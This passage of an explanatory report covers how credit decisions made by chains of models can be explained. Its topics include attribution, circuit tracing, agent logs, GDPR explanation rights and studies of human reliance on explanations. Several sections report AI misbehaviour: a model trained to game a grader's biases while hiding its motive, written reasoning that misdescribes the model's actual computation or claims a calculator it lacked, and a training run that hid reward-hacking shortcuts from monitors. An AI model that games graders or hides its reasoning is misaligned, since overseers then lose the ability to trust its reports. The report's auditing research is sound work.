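C is the contribution of the earlier model's output to the final result. D is how much that output differs between the applicant and the person she is compared with, and dᵢ is the part of D that comes from input i. The parts add up to D, so the contributions cᵢ add up to C, and the total stays the same at every stage of the chain.

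Suppose the lender's scorecard gives 120 points to someone without debts and deducts two for each percentage point of debt ratio. The average applicant has a debt ratio of 30% and gets 60 points. The refused applicant has a ratio of 40% and gets 40 points, so her debt ratio contributes −20. A tenant then applies and gets the same points as her in every row, but the classifier has misread three of the tenant's twelve monthly rent payments as loan repayments, which added 7.5 percentage points to the tenant's debt ratio.

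| | Applicant with the sister | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled payments, as a share of income | 20% | 7.5% |
| Real debt repayments | 20% | 32.5% |
| Contribution of the mislabelled payments | −40 | −15 |
| Contribution of the real repayments | +20 | −5 |
| Contribution of the debt ratio | −20 | −20 |
| Score with the correct labels | 200 | 175 |

For the tenant, the calculation is 7.5 × (−20/10) = −15, so the error accounts for three quarters of her −20. The other applicant's error subtracted 40 points, twice the contribution of her whole debt ratio, because her real debts were below average and partly offset it. A letter that listed only "debt ratio: −20" for each of them would hide this difference.

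Chen and colleagues tried the method on home equity credit data. They built a fraud score and a credit score and fed both into a bank's model, which seemed to depend mostly on the two scores. Passing the contributions back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how long ago she had last missed a payment. When the researchers hid the five inputs that the method ranked as most important, out of 22, the predictions changed about as much as when they hid the five chosen by the best methods that need access to every model.

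Companies can use this method without showing each other their models. The bank tells the credit agency how much the agency's score contributed, and the agency divides that figure among its own inputs and sends the results back. All the companies have to cooperate and compare the applicant with the same people. The explanation depends on who those people are. In a model predicting deaths over 15 years, a 74-year-old man's age and sex counted for a lot when researchers compared him with the general population. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more.

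The method has weaknesses. If the applicant's debt ratio equals that of the person she is compared with, D is zero, and the method sets the contributions of everything behind the ratio to zero. For an applicant with an average ratio of 30%, two thirds of it mislabelled transfers, the explanation would show no effect from the error, although she lost 40 points because of it. Comparing her with many people and averaging the results makes this less likely. The method can also give different explanations for two models with identical results. Chen and colleagues therefore consider exact methods or readable models more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, but they note that neither may be feasible when each company keeps its model secret.

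### Contributing and being decisive

An error is decisive if correcting it would have changed the decision. The label on the transfers to the sister was decisive, because the correct label would have brought the score to 200. The tenant's error contributed to her refusal but was not decisive, since 175 points would still have been too few.

Passing the contributions back from the decision itself does not remove this problem. The average applicant has 215 points and gets the loan, while the tenant has 55 fewer and is refused. If the method divides the refusal in proportion to the points, the rent error accounts for 15/55, or 27%, of it. That figure is correct as a contribution, but the tenant could easily take it to mean that correcting the error might get her the loan.

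Testing one error at a time can also be misleading. Suppose the lender also mistakenly recorded one of the tenant's bills as late, which lowered her score by 25 points. Correcting only the rent gives 175 points and correcting only the bill gives 185. Neither score is enough for approval, so neither error seems decisive. Correcting both gives 200, which is enough. The lender should therefore rerun the chain with all the doubtful items corrected together, as well as separately.

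Knowing whether an error was decisive tells an applicant whether to contest this refusal. Knowing how much the error contributed also helps her, even if the refusal stands, because correcting it would leave her 25 points short next time instead of 40.

The contribution of the classifier as a whole is harder to determine because the chain cannot run without it. The lender has to compare it with a substitute, such as the previous version or a clerk who labels transactions by hand. If the clerk would also have mistaken the transfers for loan repayments, replacing the classifier with the clerk changes nothing, even though the label was wrong.

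### Removing parts of a neural network

Engineers test the parts inside a neural network in a similar way, by removing or altering a part and running the network again. They can set the part's output to zero, replace it with its average, or insert the value it had for a different input. These methods can give different results, and setting the output to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

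Networks also often have parts that can replace each other. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two parts is working and 0 if neither is. Removing either part alone doesn't change the output, so neither would seem to contribute, but removing both changes the output to 0.

Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, address this with "component attribution", which estimates how removing any part of the network would change a particular result. Their method, COAR, removes many random groups of parts, records the output each time, and fits a linear formula that gives every part a number. For the network with two interchangeable parts, the formula would give each part 0.5 if all four combinations were equally common. These numbers show that both parts matter but, as with SHAP, they can mislead anyone who uses them to predict a single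 change, because removing only one part would not lower the output.

In five experiments, Shah and colleagues used these numbers to change how networks behaved without further training, which is good evidence that the numbers identify parts that matter. An engineer at the lender might use them to find and weaken the parts that push family transfers towards the label "loan repayment". She would not learn from them what those parts do, however, so the numbers cover UNESCO's "contribution" but not "functioning".

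### Circuit tracing in language models

Researchers who study language models have also tried to work out how each component functions. This is difficult partly because a single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025 by the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that replaces the neurons with units that are easier to interpret.

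Each layer of a language model typically has two steps. Attention moves information between words, and a set of neurons then processes the information at each word. The researchers trained a replacement for the neurons, made of units called features, to reproduce the neurons' output while keeping few features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the largest replacement had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas.

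The replacement only approximates the original model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases. To study a particular text, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which make up the remaining difference, and copy the original model's attention. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original but may compute it differently.

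The researchers then draw a graph of how the features influenced one another. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of its connection to t. Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers group the remaining features by meaning and label the groups by hand.

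*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers checked the graph by altering the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with those for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

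Such interventions are the best evidence that a graph describes the original model. For many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature and measured the effect on the other. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later, but much worse after many layers because errors accumulate.

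### How much the traces explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of what happened inside the model.

One reason for the failures is that the method does not explain the model's attention, which connects words in different places. When Claude chose 1945 from three options as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that features marking option B as correct led to the answer "B", but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. If a language model labelled the lender's transactions, the crucial step might be comparing the payee's surname with the applicant's, and a graph could easily leave that out.

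Error nodes can also hide the explanation. When the researchers gave the model a request for malicious software in garbled spelling, almost everything in the graph at those words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. Unusual texts are the most likely to cause this problem, and may also be the ones the model labels wrongly.

The method can still help an auditor who suspects something specific. Anthropic researchers trained a model to cater to the known biases of an automated grader, for example by adding a verse about the task to the end of a poem, and to keep this motive secret. A feature linked to those biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers knew about the motive before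 they looked for it.

More recent work has improved the replacements and extended them to other kinds of model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), published in November, used 100 prompts to test a method that selects the most active features across all layers together, so some layers can have more than others. Two scores measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from features instead of error nodes. The method's replacement score, which rewards complete explanations, was 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a method with the same total number of active features that selects them within each layer separately. Its completeness score, which gives partial credit, was 0.902, compared with 0.894. These gains are modest, and a good score does not guarantee that a person can follow the graph or that the original model works in the same way.

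*DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator. When all 32 sets of neurons were replaced by approximations, the same prompts produced images with the same overall composition but different textures, small objects and sharp edges. That may be close enough for studying how the generator arranges a picture. But a credit decision can depend on a single detail, such as one label, which an approximation might lose.

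People also still do much of the tracing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces a model that handles both images and text, relies on human experts to work out the final circuit from the graph. A lender could pay experts to do this when investigating a recurring fault, but hardly for every refusal.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the lender saves this text as a record of how the model worked, circuit tracing offers a way to check it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked how the model had got the answer, its reply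 described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

Written reasoning can also be faithful. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model calculating the square root of 64, as its text stated. For the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. When the researchers suggested a final answer to a problem that included this cosine, the model worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote steps that led to it. Changing the suggested answer changed the steps in this case, but not in the square root problem.

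A lender could run similar tests without looking inside the model. If, according to the written reasoning, the words "loan 4471" in a payment's reference led to the label, the lender can delete those words and run the model again. If the label stays the same, the words were not necessary, and the lender should not present them as the reason without further tests.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts here are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

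| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer, when they were probably becoming more common. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. The percentages in the last row are shares of shortcuts, not of all the model's answers.

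The figures come from one small run that was not part of any production model, so they are a poor guide to how often other models hide shortcuts. But Google also looked at a comparable run in which the written reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall.

Two other developments make written reasoning harder to rely on. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model with this ability could write reasoning to suit its reader. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Its written reasoning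 would then record less of how it reaches an answer.

Written reasoning is therefore best treated as one of the model's outputs. It is worth saving, because a passage that mentions a shortcut or a guess gives an auditor something to investigate. But the absence of such a passage does little to show that the model didn't guess or take a shortcut. The text alone also does not establish the procedure "actually applied", which the Court of Justice requires organisations to explain.

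### Agents that call tools

An agent is software in which a language model chooses the next steps and calls tools, such as a database or another model. If the lender used one, the agent might fetch the applicant's transactions, call the classifier and the scorecard, decide whether to check her credit record, and pass a recommendation to a second agent that writes the letter. No engineer would have fixed the order of these steps in advance, so the sequence could differ between applicants.

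In that case the record of each decision has to include the chain itself. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects, with a minimum set of details at each stage and an entry for every handoff between agents. For the loan, such a record could contain the following:

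| Log entry | What it lets an auditor reconstruct | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool call, with the data sent and the reply | Which facts the agent had, and where they came from | Why it called this tool and not another |
| Everything the model received, including instructions and stored memory | The conditions under which it made each choice | Which parts of the text influenced it |
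| Version and settings of each model and tool | A test under the same conditions | Why a random choice went one way |
| Each handoff between agents | Where someone's data changed or went missing | Why the receiving agent relied on it |
| Each human approval | Who could have stopped the decision | Whether that person examined it |

A complete log can also show what the agent failed to do. Suppose the applicant's credit record would have shown that she had no loan to repay. If the log contains no request for that record, the auditor knows that the agent never checked it, but may not learn why. An incomplete log would not support this conclusion, because the agent might have made the request without it being logged. The AI Act's general logging duty doesn't settle whether a lender must record every tool call.

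The auditor can measure a step's contribution by restarting the agent from the saved conditions and changing one item. Language models often generate text partly at random, so a single rerun may prove little. Suppose the agent refuses the applicant in 90 out of 100 runs with the wrong label and in 10 out of 100 with the correct one. The wrong label then raises the chance of a refusal by 80 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the label mattered, but it doesn't prove what the agent would have done on the day with the correct label.

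Reruns are also difficult in practice. The auditor has to use saved replies or a copy of the tools, since the real ones may have changed or might send the applicant a second refusal. But once she corrects the label, the agent may request information that it did not request originally, and the log will contain no reply. A lender that wants to be able to repeat its decisions therefore has to keep test versions of its tools as well as the logs.

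### Which duties current methods can meet

Organisations can already report the input and output of a separate model, rule or data source and, with some care, its contribution to the decision. They can also estimate some contributions of parts inside a large neural network, but usually cannot fully explain how those parts work.

| Duty | Can current methods meet it? | What the organisation needs |
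|---|---|---|
| Report each component's input and output in a case | Yes | Saved data from every step |
| Say whether a known error was decisive | Yes for a fixed chain; as a probability for an agent | The ability to rerun the chain, including combinations of errors |
| Report each component's contribution to a score | Usually | A stated comparison and, where suppliers are involved, their cooperation |
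| Describe how components feed one another, under the AI Act's Annex IV | Yes | Design documents; logs as well if an agent chooses the steps |
| Explain the functioning of a scorecard or written rule | Yes | The points table or the rule |
| Explain why a large neural network produced a particular output | Only in part, and not reliably | Access to the model, expert time and intervention tests |

The duty in the last row need not prevent the lender from explaining the refusal. The lender needs only the saved labels and one more run of the scorecard and the rule to tell the applicant which label caused the refusal, even if nobody can explain why the network chose that label.

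## What people receive and what they can do with it

Companies that receive requests for an explanation seldom answer in as much detail as the lender could.

### What insurers tell their customers

Researchers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden recruited one customer from each of 26 home insurers to test the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Between December 2018 and May 2021, these customers asked how their insurers automatically set their premiums. The researchers chose home insurance because many companies sell much the same product and the data are not very sensitive.

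Twenty-four insurers replied, one within two hours and another after two and a half months. Excluding attachments, the replies ranged from 45 to 661 words. Insurers often mentioned factors such as the customer's address and age, but far fewer explained how these affected the price. Two Danish companies disclosed the exact price reductions they had applied. Another explained the direction of an effect, for example that living in an area with few burglaries lowers the premium. Three of the four Dutch insurers gave no specific factors and cited business confidentiality.

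Some insurers denied making automated decisions. One in Finland described a price as an offer rather than a decision, another said that an employee made the final decision, and a Polish company called its software merely supportive. They may have been right about the law. The GDPR may not require an explanation if a premium does not significantly affect the customer or if an employee really decides, in which case these companies told their customers more than they had to. The replies are weak evidence that insurers broke the law, but they indicate what a customer can expect to receive.

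In spring 2021, 12 customers in Germany made a similar request to 11 household insurers while researchers observed them. None of the customers had used the right before. Several struggled to find out where to send the request, and one insurer explained the right only in a PDF linked from its privacy page. One insurer replied with a consent form for advertising. Another never answered, and when the customer telephoned, he learned that nobody read emails sent to the address it gave for data protection.

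Two customers of the same German insurer received different answers. One got a list of factors, while the other learned that the company multiplies a risk charge by the living space and then deducts any discounts. The most useful reply from any of the insurers listed the factors with their weights, so the customer could consider how to lower her premium.

All these requests predate the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case that organisations must explain the procedure they actually applied. Newer evidence mostly concerns access to personal data in general. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed 121 access requests from the group's own cases since 2018, with no more than two per company. Of these, 16.5% received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% an incomplete one, and almost 30% none. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because people who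 get a good reply have little reason to start a case.

*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) was more favourable. It compared replies from major online services in 2018 and 2023 and judged the process satisfactory at nearly all of them, although the amount of data varied greatly. Both findings could be right, since a company can have a convenient download page and still leave data out of the file.

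Courts and regulators have started to clarify the right to an explanation. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculated individual scores. In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on a draft about the right to an explanation. The same month, it published a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

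### The fine against Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against the ride-hailing company Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case, which concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation could become permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

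The authority found that Uber had made these decisions without human involvement, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. It also found that Uber had told drivers less about the decisions than Article 13 requires.

The missing information made it harder for drivers to defend themselves. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software looked for unnecessary detours and for drivers who accepted trips without intending to complete them. A driver who took a longer route because of a closed road could easily explain this, but only if he knew that the detour had caused his suspension and he had someone to tell.

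The case began when 171 French drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association. The association complained on their behalf to the French data protection authority (CNIL) in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

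The drivers therefore waited about six years for a ruling on the deactivations, and the fine does not compensate them. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for damages.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company says its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

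PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, while the maximum is 4%. The published summary does not divide the amount between the two violations, so it is unclear how much of the fine is for the missing information.

### Whether explanations help people judge advice

The loan officer is supposed to catch errors before they lead to a refusal. Two sets of experiments published in 2021 gave researchers reason to doubt that explanations help with this.

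In experiments with 3,800 people in total, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated its estimate, while others used the same model without seeing the calculation. Participants who saw the calculation of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the calculation also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a problem for Rudin's view, because people who can read a model may still overlook its errors.

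Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their answers, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Later reviews broadly agree. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help. But in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, explanations added only a little to the benefit of AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit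 may be smaller. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or a set of similar examples) made no significant difference.

Explanations may work better when people find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. It measured "synergy", which is the joint result minus the result of whichever did better alone, so a negative number means that the two did worse together. The figures below are in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

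| | Participants did not learn the correct answers | Participants learned the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The negative result for explanations without feedback is fairly clear. The positive result with feedback is uncertain, because its interval includes zero and it is based on 24 measurements, compared with 148 without feedback. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

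A loan officer usually gets no such feedback, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But the lender could give officers feedback on the labels. If a customer proves that a payment labelled as a loan repayment was a gift, the lender could tell the officer who approved the label, so that the officer can learn which labels to doubt.

### Trust and correct judgement

People can become more confident in a decision without making a better one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy on difficult questions was 37.0% when they answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they then saw an explanation, while their confidence rose. They would have done better to copy the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time. The sample was probably small, as the reported statistics fit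 about 27 participants.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by language models. People relied more on the AI when it was right than when it was wrong, especially if they saw only its prediction. Explanations increased their reliance, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it needs to be repeated, but the result resembles Bansal's.

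Trust can also fall for a good reason. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies that measured how well clinicians did with explanations. Compared with unexplained advice, five found better results, six found no effect and two found worse results. Ten studies measured attitudes such as trust, which rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three. In some cases trust fell because the explanation accompanied wrong advice. In those cases, a hospital that treated lower trust as a failure would discourage doctors from spotting mistakes.

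Some results are favourable. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training assessed radiology reports with an AI's help. Their final judgements were considerably more likely to match experts' when they had an explanation. The analysis used the majority answer of several people, so it may not show how well one patient would do alone.

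In most of these experiments, people use advice to judge something other than themselves, such as an apartment or a review, so the results are better evidence about loan officers than about applicants. An applicant only has to recognise whether the lender's facts about her are true. A list of labelled transactions might not improve an officer's average accuracy but still let the applicant find the transfer to her sister at once.

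### What legal experts made of the explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed several kinds of explanation to people who work on AI and law in *The explanation dialogues*. Their example was a bank that uses an opaque model to decide credit applications without human involvement. The explanations included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which show similar applicants who received a different result. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals.

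The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They gave mixed answers about whether the explanations met the GDPR's requirements, and the researchers could not name one method that did. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help someone use her rights. They also said the bank and the customer might want different things from an explanation.

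The sample was small, and the researchers selected the participants for their expertise, so the results do not show how common these opinions are among lawyers. The study also covered only the GDPR, because the AI Act was still a draft when the researchers designed it. But its findings fit the Court of Justice's later reasoning that people need to understand a decision in order to contest it. If specialists in AI law struggle with a chart of SHAP values, a bank should not assume that its customers will understand one.

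### Grounds for reversing a decision

Even if the applicant understands the explanation, she still needs an argument that should persuade the lender to change its decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations do not provide one.

Contesting a decision differs from seeking "recourse", which means finding out how to get a better result next time. An applicant who is refused a loan seeks recourse by accepting the refusal and changing her circumstances, whereas she contests the refusal by arguing that the lender misjudged her. Her argument does not depend on changing the lender's values, because the lender already aims to lend to people who will repay.

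The lender cannot know who will repay, so it approves people whose estimated probability of repayment is above a threshold, τ. Let p(x) be the true probability for people with the applicant's correct data, x. The lender has only its model's estimate, p̂, and the data in its file, x̃, which may contain errors. A refusal can be wrong in two ways:

- On the correct data, the lender should have approved her, because p(x) > τ although p̂(x̃) ≤ τ. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal "epistemically contestable".
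- She would in fact have repaid, whatever her data suggested. They call this "normatively contestable", and it is the stronger ground, because the refusal then defeats the lender's own purpose.

Standard explanations do not reliably reveal either kind of error. Suppose a loan applicant with 199 points learns from a counterfactual explanation that one more point would have got her the loan. She may reasonably feel that she and an applicant with 200 points should get the same decision. If so, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake might be approving the applicant with 200 points. The feeling that similar applicants should be treated alike can also be wrong. A bank, for example, has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

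LIME has a similar weakness. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. The model probably makes an error for applicants like her, but the error may be too small to change the decision about her, or may apply only to a slightly different loan. Anchors can conflict with a person's idea of a sufficient reason, such as a high salary, but again the mistake may concern somebody else. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of these results mathematically. They accept that such conflicts can be a starting point for a challenge, but most models make errors somewhere, so the existence of an error is a poor reason by itself to reverse a particular decision.

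### Three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should carry more weight. One is disagreement among models that are equally well supported. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training process. Suppose the lender repeated its whole procedure 100 times with different choices, and 30 of the resulting models approved an applicant while 70 refused her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. In general, the probability that a model chosen in this way gets her wrong is at least

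min(share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

They want lenders to report this figure for each applicant. It shows that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to look at her file again. It does not mean there is a 30% chance that her refusal was wrong, because the 30 models that approve her may be the mistaken ones.

An applicant can also offer evidence that an input was wrong. If she proves that the lender used incorrect data about her, and the same model would approve her on the correct data, the lender should reverse its decision. It could reject this argument only by doubting its own model. To make the argument, she needs to see the data the lender used and to have "what-if access", meaning that she can ask what the model would do with a limited number of other inputs. The Court of Justice took a step towards such access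 when it suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result.

Finally, the model may have left out an overriding fact. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she could produce earlier drafts. A loan applicant might show that she has savings at another bank, if the scorecard has no row for savings. Those savings can show that she would repay, even though the model was right given the data it had. The model cannot take them into account, so a person at the lender has to be willing and able to do so.

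Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU already have some legal rights to these kinds of evidence. The right to see one's data supports the second kind most directly. The GDPR seems to offer less support for a right to learn how 99 other models would have decided, especially since most lenders will never have trained those models.

### Which errors counterfactuals can reveal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, take a philosophical approach. They consider a decision contestable if the affected person has enough information to demand that the organisation revoke it. Justifying the use of a model for everyone is a separate task for experts and requires evidence about the model's overall reliability. A person contesting a single decision has to find the error herself.

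Counterfactuals take little computing power to calculate, and people learn in childhood to reason about what might have been. But Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got a loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she can discover the error only if it also tells her the figure it used.

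They suggest letting people put their own counterfactuals to the model a limited number of times. People could then test their own suspicions instead of relying on the one change that the organisation selected. This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for similar reasons. The limit would make it harder for a competitor to copy the model.

### Contesting the misread rent

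The tenant is a harder case than the applicant with the sister, because the tenant reaches 200 points only if the lender corrects both the misread rent and the bill it wrongly recorded as late.

| What the tenant receives | What she learns | Does it justify a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| "You needed 40 more points for debt ratio" | Nothing about the rent or the bill | No |
| Her transactions with their labels | The lender counted three rent payments as debts | Not by itself |
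| The model's answer with the rent corrected | She would still be refused | No |
| The model's answer with the rent and the bill corrected | She would get the loan | Yes, if she can prove both errors |
| The decisions of 100 equally good scoring models | How far the result depended on the choice of model | Only a reason for another look |

The test that Freiesleben and colleagues propose compares the lender's file with all of her true data, so both errors have to be corrected together. The rent error alone does not justify a reversal, but with both corrected, the lender's own rule approves her.

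A counterfactual is especially unlikely to reveal the misread rent, because correcting the rent alone doesn't reverse the refusal. A program that searched her bank transactions might find the combination of rent and bill, but only if it also treated the bill as changeable. It might just as easily recommend paying off a real loan.

Comparing many scoring models would not expose the error either. They would all receive the same inflated debt ratio from the classifier, so they might agree on the refusal and make it look well founded. The mathematical result about disagreeing models assumes that the applicant's data are correct.

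An overriding fact might help the tenant where the other evidence fails. If she could not prove that she had paid the bill on time, she could still show the lender savings that its scorecard ignores. Her tenancy agreement would correct an existing input rather than add a new fact, because it would prove that the rent payments were not loan repayments.

Repeated queries would help her most, provided she first received the labelled transactions and her payment record, because she can't test an error until she suspects it. If the lender's tool returned scores, she would need only two queries, one for each correction, because she could add the two gains and see that together they bring her to 200. If it returned only "approved" or "refused", she would need a third query to test both corrections at once. If the lender allowed only two of these queries, she would get two more refusals and no sign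 that the errors had together caused the original refusal.
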